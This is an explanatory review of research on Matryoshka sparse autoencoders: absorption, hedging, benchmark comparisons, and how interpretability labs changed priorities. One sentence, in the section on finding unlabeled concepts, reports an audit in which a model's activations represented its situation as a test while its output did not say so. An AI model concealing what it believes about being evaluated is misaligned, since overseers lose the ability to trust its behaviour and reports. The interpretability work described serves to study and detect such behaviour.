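Parent latents stopped firing in the standard SAE when their children appeared, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions almost matched the true ones. In Nabeshima's original version of this experiment, most runs recovered the features, but some left one or two latents stuck in a bad state. Parent directions also contained a little of their children's directions, even when every batch included every possible prefix. As the tilt in the two-feature example suggests, adding prefixes doesn't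 remove this mixing.

The small tree was built to produce absorption, so success on it shows only that the method can work. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a much larger test with 16,384 artificial features, some hierarchical or correlated, and SAEs with only 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best and detected them most accurately, despite poor reconstruction. Their lead shrank at low L0, apparently because many latents had died.

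### "Lily" and "Sue" in a story model

Nabeshima next studied a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. She trained standard SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents to see what happened to general concepts as the dictionary grew. The SAE with 300 latents has a latent for female words, which fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often doesn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own latents.

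She then trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents each, and looked in each for the latent whose activity best matched the original "female words" latent. The best match in the Matryoshka SAE had a correlation of 0.98, while the one in the standard SAE fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE also had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", so it kept the general concept along with the specific ones.

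At most places in the model, the Matryoshka SAE preserved the latents of the smaller SAEs better than a standard SAE with the same L0, with exceptions only at the very start. Nabeshima still found a few apparent cases of absorption, though they seemed rarer. The comparison somewhat favors her method because it uses the latents of small SAEs as the reference, and a short Matryoshka prefix has nearly the same training task as a small SAE.

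### Gemma 2 2B

The joint paper's main experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The prefixes contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. There were five of these SAEs, with average L0 values from 20 to 320, and the team compared them with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with BatchTopK came out as follows:

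| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate comes from the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues, which looks for words that a letter's main latents miss. The count of latents per letter includes each additional latent that clearly improves a classifier for that letter.

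A tenfold drop in absorption seems worth the loss of two percentage points of explained variance. The effect on the language model may be even smaller, because at higher L0 values it predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. The earlier run, at layer 8 with 36,864 latents, gave absorption rates of about 0.03 and 0.29, so the improvement isn't limited to one layer. But the test covers only spelling, and a method could do well on first letters without preserving other kinds of general concepts.

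Three other tests looked at a wider range of concepts:

- Sparse probing picks the latent most closely related to a labeled concept, such as a text's language or its author's profession, and measures how well a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on skewed data, for example with only male professors and female nurses, then switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier recognizes professions on balanced data.
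- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most closely tied to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than those for other classes.

Matryoshka SAEs beat every other design on SCR and TPP. On sparse probing, they beat BatchTopK at every L0 and led all designs at low L0, although results were mixed in the earlier run. Automated interpretability scores, which rate a language model's descriptions of latents, were about the same as for BatchTopK. In the earlier run, early latents scored slightly higher than their BatchTopK counterparts and later ones slightly lower, but the differences were small enough to be noise.

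The SCR and TPP results are now weaker evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested both scores on artificial data where the true features are known. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched those features. SCR correlated reasonably well with the match (0.65) when ten latents were switched off, but it still ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When 50 or more were switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using either score. He did not audit the absorption test, because it diagnoses one fault and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

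### Larger dictionaries and shared directions

Matryoshka training is meant to help most with large dictionaries, since splitting and absorption get worse as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging over three L0 values. Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure as they grew, while other designs often got worse. When larger dictionaries perform worse, a researcher has to train SAEs of several sizes and guess which one has the right level of detail for a given question.

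The team also used meta-SAEs to check whether Matryoshka latents were less composite than BatchTopK latents. In a separate run, they used SAEs with 36,864 latents and meta-SAEs a quarter of that size. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK decoder directions but only 42% in Matryoshka ones. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant. Nesting therefore makes latents less composite, but they still share a good deal of information with one another and are not atomic.

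### The SAEBench comparison

*SAEBench* gives the broadest comparison: its published version evaluates more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Besides the tests above, it measures how well the language model works with the reconstruction, how well an SAE can remove dangerous biology knowledge from the model, and whether an edit can change one fact about something while leaving others alone. The last test, RAVEL, turns the informal Tokyo experiment into a benchmark. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its residents speak French.

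At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Above 200, they often had no advantage. But at L0 values below 100, they ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and behind Gated SAEs, which use a separate gate to decide whether each latent is active.

*SAEBench* also refines the absorption test to allow for partial failures and for cases where several latents carry the first-letter information. For each word that a supervised classifier classifies correctly, it measures the share of the SAE's first-letter information that comes from latents other than the main ones. The new version also works in late layers, where switching a latent off no longer affects the spelling task because the model has already moved the information elsewhere.

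As dictionaries grew, absorption got worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. According to the main text, Matryoshka was the only design whose disentanglement, the separation of independent concepts into different latents, improved with size. In an appendix, however, the SCR scores of ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although from a much lower level. All the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones also received more computation.

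These results are not an independent replication, because Karvonen and Nanda worked on both papers and the joint paper took its comparison SAEs and tests from *SAEBench*. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the SCR advantage disappeared. *SAEBench* plausibly attributes this to the smaller model handling concepts such as professions less well, but most of the favorable evidence still comes from one language model.

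### Costs, null results and design choices

Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE. Peter and Søgaard, with three prefixes and an efficient decoder, report that each step took about 1.25 times as long as usual. Later savings can offset some of this extra time, because a user who needs only a small dictionary can keep a prefix and discard the rest. Peter and Søgaard compared such prefixes with standard SAEs cut down to the same size by keeping the most important latents. The prefixes reconstructed activations better, but the latents of the cut-down SAEs were easier to interpret.

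Bussmann and colleagues found no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on a model trained only on chess, where researchers know many of the relevant features in advance. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board and matched known features about as well as other designs when L0 was below 150, and somewhat worse above that. The chess model's vectors have only 512 entries, so a code with 150 active latents is not very sparse. This may explain why Matryoshka SAEs did worse at high L0, but not why they had no advantage at low L0.

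Nesting also does not directly make separate training runs learn the same latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that a different run or sparsity level will produce the same ones.

The joint paper tested the main design choices with ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) on Gemma with 200 million training tokens. The results below compare each variant with the standard version, which uses five equally weighted, fixed prefixes. "Prediction" means how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction.

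| Change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each prefix's error by the number of latents it adds | Prediction | Absorption, SCR |
| Stop the errors of longer prefixes from adjusting earlier latents | Absorption at low L0 | Prediction, sparse probing, SCR |
| Use three prefixes | Prediction | Absorption, SCR |
| Use ten prefixes | Absorption, slightly | Prediction, automated interpretability |

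Putting more weight on the full dictionary, or using fewer prefixes, makes the SAE more like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which improves prediction but increases absorption. Bussmann and colleagues kept the weights equal because the gap in prediction between the two kinds of SAE closed with longer training, larger dictionaries and higher L0 values.

The smaller differences in these ablations may not be real. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of prefixes, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance would explain: four measures of reconstruction, two from an expanded sparse-probing test with 113 datasets, and one from RAVEL. On SCR with five or ten latents switched off, a different variant scored best for each seed. The ablations' findings on prediction are therefore more reliable than those on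 SCR, and there is little reason to rely on a single training run when choosing between three prefixes and five.

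## Later tests of Matryoshka SAEs and the dispute over the usefulness of SAEs

The short prefixes that protect a Matryoshka SAE's general latents from absorption are small dictionaries, which tend to mix correlated features into one latent. This is called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argued that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

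### Why a narrow dictionary mixes features

The parent-child example shows the effect with a single latent. The input is again p with probability 0.3, p + c with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. The latent has no bias and uses one direction of length 1 for both encoding and decoding. If that direction tilts from p towards c by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

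The first term comes from the input p, which a tilted latent reconstructs imperfectly, and the second from p + c, which it reconstructs better.

| Tilt from p towards c | Error on p | Error on p + c | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 17° | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |

The best tilt is about 17 degrees. Some tilt reduces the overall error however rare the child is, because at small angles the error on p grows with the square of the tilt, while the gain on p + c grows in proportion to the tilt. Swapping the two probabilities, so that the child accompanies the parent three times out of four, raises the best tilt to about 40 degrees, and the latent becomes an almost equal mixture of p and c.

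A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix hedging, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it tilts. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and absorption from the pressure for sparsity. Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, but a researcher who chooses a narrower SAE to avoid it will get more hedging.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two artificial features and varied how often the features occurred together. When the features were independent, the latent learned only one of them. When they were positively correlated, it mixed in some of the other, unless the L1 penalty was strong and the correlation weak. When they were negatively correlated, the latent learned one feature minus a little of the other, and raising the penalty did not help. An SAE with one latent per feature separated the features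 in both correlated cases.

These calculations describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 plain ReLU SAEs on artificial data, most of it with nested features. None recovered all the features, and none merged a pair in the way the theory of the minimum predicts.

### Measuring hedging in language models

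If an existing latent contains a piece of a feature that has no latent of its own, then adding a latent for that feature should draw the piece out. Chanin and colleagues turned this idea into a score, the hedging degree:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens, add 64 latents, and train it on another 250 million.
2. Train a copy without the extra latents on the same tokens.
3. Compare each original latent's decoder direction in the two SAEs.
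4. Measure how much of the difference lies in the space that the 64 new decoder directions span, and subtract the same quantity for 64 random directions. The average over all original latents is the hedging degree.

They used decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder alone.

On Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the score was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths, and it never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Some of the decline with width may come from the method, because adding 64 latents disturbs a dictionary of 128 far more than one of 65,536, where most latents would change little.

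For example, the team added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The "rel" latent had apparently been representing part of the style-sheet feature.

The shortest prefix in the joint Matryoshka paper's main experiment has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where ordinary SAEs hedge heavily. So it is reasonable to infer that Matryoshka SAEs hedge too, and the team confirmed this on artificial data.

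### Re-weighting the prefixes

Absorption subtracts the child feature from the parent latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted each prefix's error separately so that the two effects could cancel out. In an artificial example with one parent feature and three child features, giving the short prefix a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect SAE. A much larger weight led to hedging, and a much smaller one led to absorption.

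They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each shorter prefix's weight was a fixed fraction of the next longer one's. A fraction of 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of about 0.32, beat both the ordinary Matryoshka SAE and the standard SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and still did well on absorption. SCR scores were better with higher weights for the short prefixes, which the researchers could not explain. In a later audit, Chanin found SCR and TPP unreliable, so sparse probing and splitting are the better evidence.

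The improvement is partial because one weight per prefix can't suit every parent feature. The right balance for each parent depends on how often its children occur. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, and expect hedging and absorption to remain in the meantime.

### Do the latents form real hierarchies?

Even a dictionary with intact general latents might not relate them sensibly to the specific ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on images. They trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents, on the internal representations of three models, including CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. For each SAE, they drew a graph of parent and child latents using a method from *CFM* (2026), a study of an interpretable vision model. One latent counts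 as another's parent if it is active during at least 90% of the other's activity, weighted by strength.

Two of the designs were Matryoshka SAEs. One nests dictionary sizes, as Bussmann and Nabeshima's does. The other, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, nests sparsity levels: it reconstructs the input from the 64 most active latents, then from the top 128, and so on. On CLIP, the graphs differed greatly:

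| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents with children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |

The nested-size SAE thus produced a smaller and shallower hierarchy than the SAE without nesting. Most of the latents in its hierarchy were broad, and children were more specific than their parents no more often than expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues trained the TopK and nested-size SAEs without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, which may have shrunk both graphs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a latent's position in a Matryoshka dictionary places it in a meaningful tree.

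Nesting sparsity produced more convincing families of latents. One parent latent for birds had a child for chickens, which had its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appeared under birds, presumably because of their wings. Another parent, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which makes sense as a group only because CLIP learned from text as well as images.

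Grandien and colleagues also distinguished two forms of absorption. In hard absorption, the general (parent) latent is off when the specific (child) latent fires. In soft absorption, the parent stays on but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. They looked for the soft form by checking how often a parent fired at least as strongly as its child, and whether the strengths of parents and children rose together. The average correlation was positive for every design, but each design had many families with a negative correlation.

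They conclude that Matryoshka training reduces hard absorption but leaves SAEs open to the soft kind. Their data support the second claim better, because the 90% rule excludes most cases of hard absorption before any comparison begins. The evidence on hard absorption comes mainly from the first-letter tests on language models. A weaker parent isn't always a fault, since a model's confidence that a picture shows an egg may be higher than its confidence that the egg is a chicken's. But soft absorption would mislead someone who reads a latent's strength as the amount of a concept present, and the standard absorption rate might not reveal it.

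### Tree SAE and Matching Pursuit SAE

Two latents can also fire together without sharing a meaning. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" that also fires very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". Another latent that fires on those two words therefore appears to be its child. Links like this could appear in any graph based on joint activity, including those of Grandien and colleagues.

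A Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each child latent to a parent, lets the child fire only when the parent does, and periodically moves dead children to busier parents. Cao and colleagues compared it with Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 Small, using about 24,000 latents. For each candidate pair, they trained a classifier to detect when the child was active, then checked whether the decoder directions of both parent and child were among the five closest to the classifier's direction. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAEs, but Cao and colleagues devised this test themselves, and it favors what their training loss encourages. The two designs scored about the same on absorption, and the Tree SAE had many more dead latents.

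Costa and colleagues' Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left over. It recovered structure that a Matryoshka SAE missed in artificial data with correlations both within and between levels of a hierarchy. In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, it had the best reconstruction but more absorption than a plain TopK SAE.

### SAEs against simple baselines

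All of these studies compare SAEs with other SAEs. In early 2025, several teams instead tested whether SAEs beat simpler tools at practical tasks. One such tool is the linear probe, a classifier trained directly on activation vectors from labeled examples. According to Chanin and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than baselines at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations.

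Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes in conditions that should favor them: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. If a latent already corresponds to the concept, a classifier that uses it should depend less on the training data. SAE probes did win on some individual datasets. But when the team selected from a set of methods, adding SAE probes to the set gave no consistent gain over using the baselines alone. This counts against SAE probes more than a lower average score would, because even a weak method can be useful if it succeeds where others fail.

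SAEs also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and badly labeled datasets, until the team found simple methods that did about as well. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which early successes disappeared once the team worked hard on the baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the training data did not cover, and found that SAEs did worse than linear probes. The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research partly for this reason, even though two of its members, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped develop newer SAE designs.

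It is less clear how far these failures extend to Matryoshka SAEs, which were only a few months old at the time. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons why SAEs lose to baselines. If so, a design that reduces absorption should narrow the gap, and Matryoshka SAEs did lead the other designs on sparse probing in *SAEBench*. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* concludes from the same benchmark that when labels are available, linear probes and small networks trained on the raw activations often match or beat SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also warn that the better reconstruction of newer SAE designs may be a poor guide to their practical value. The results so far show that Matryoshka SAEs can detect known concepts better than other SAEs, but not that they are the best tool for this task.

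### Finding concepts that nobody has labeled

Supporters reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong use for an SAE. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, while an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* calls this ability the clearest advantage of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs are useful for tasks they didn't test.

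The reply is sound but limited, and it changes why absorption and hedging matter. Someone browsing for unknown concepts has no labels to show that a latent misses some of its cases. SAEs also compete with other discovery methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Like SAEs, this method needs no labels. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it helped reveal cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

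### What the laboratories did next

Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs after its negative results. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a large open collection of interpretability tools for studying problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They made the collection because researchers were increasingly using SAEs to trace how models carry out complex, multi-step behavior, which is a different purpose from classifying prompts.

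The new SAEs use Matryoshka training. On its *Gemma Scope* page, the company says this training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws in them, and its developers particularly wanted to reduce absorption. Matryoshka training had thus become attractive for large general-purpose collections within a year of its publication. Researchers have also adopted it for images. *CFM* combines it with BatchTopK in a dictionary of 8,192 concepts, of which an average of 12 are active for each image patch.

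Less than three weeks before the release, the DeepMind team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress. The release is compatible with this change, because a laboratory can supply better dictionaries to people who use them while spending less of its own research time on improving them.

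Anthropic made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. SAE dictionaries are one way of finding such components, so they are now less central to the team's work, but the change is not a judgment on any particular SAE design. The team now sees more promise in translating activations into text, though not yet enough to rely on it as the main defense. Anthropic continued to work on SAEs in the meantime, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a study of a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

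Some researchers now question whether models need a learned dictionary at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that individual neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated SAEs. He presents this as a working hypothesis. His argument also concerns the neurons inside a model's layers, whereas most of the SAEs in the Matryoshka experiments decompose the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.
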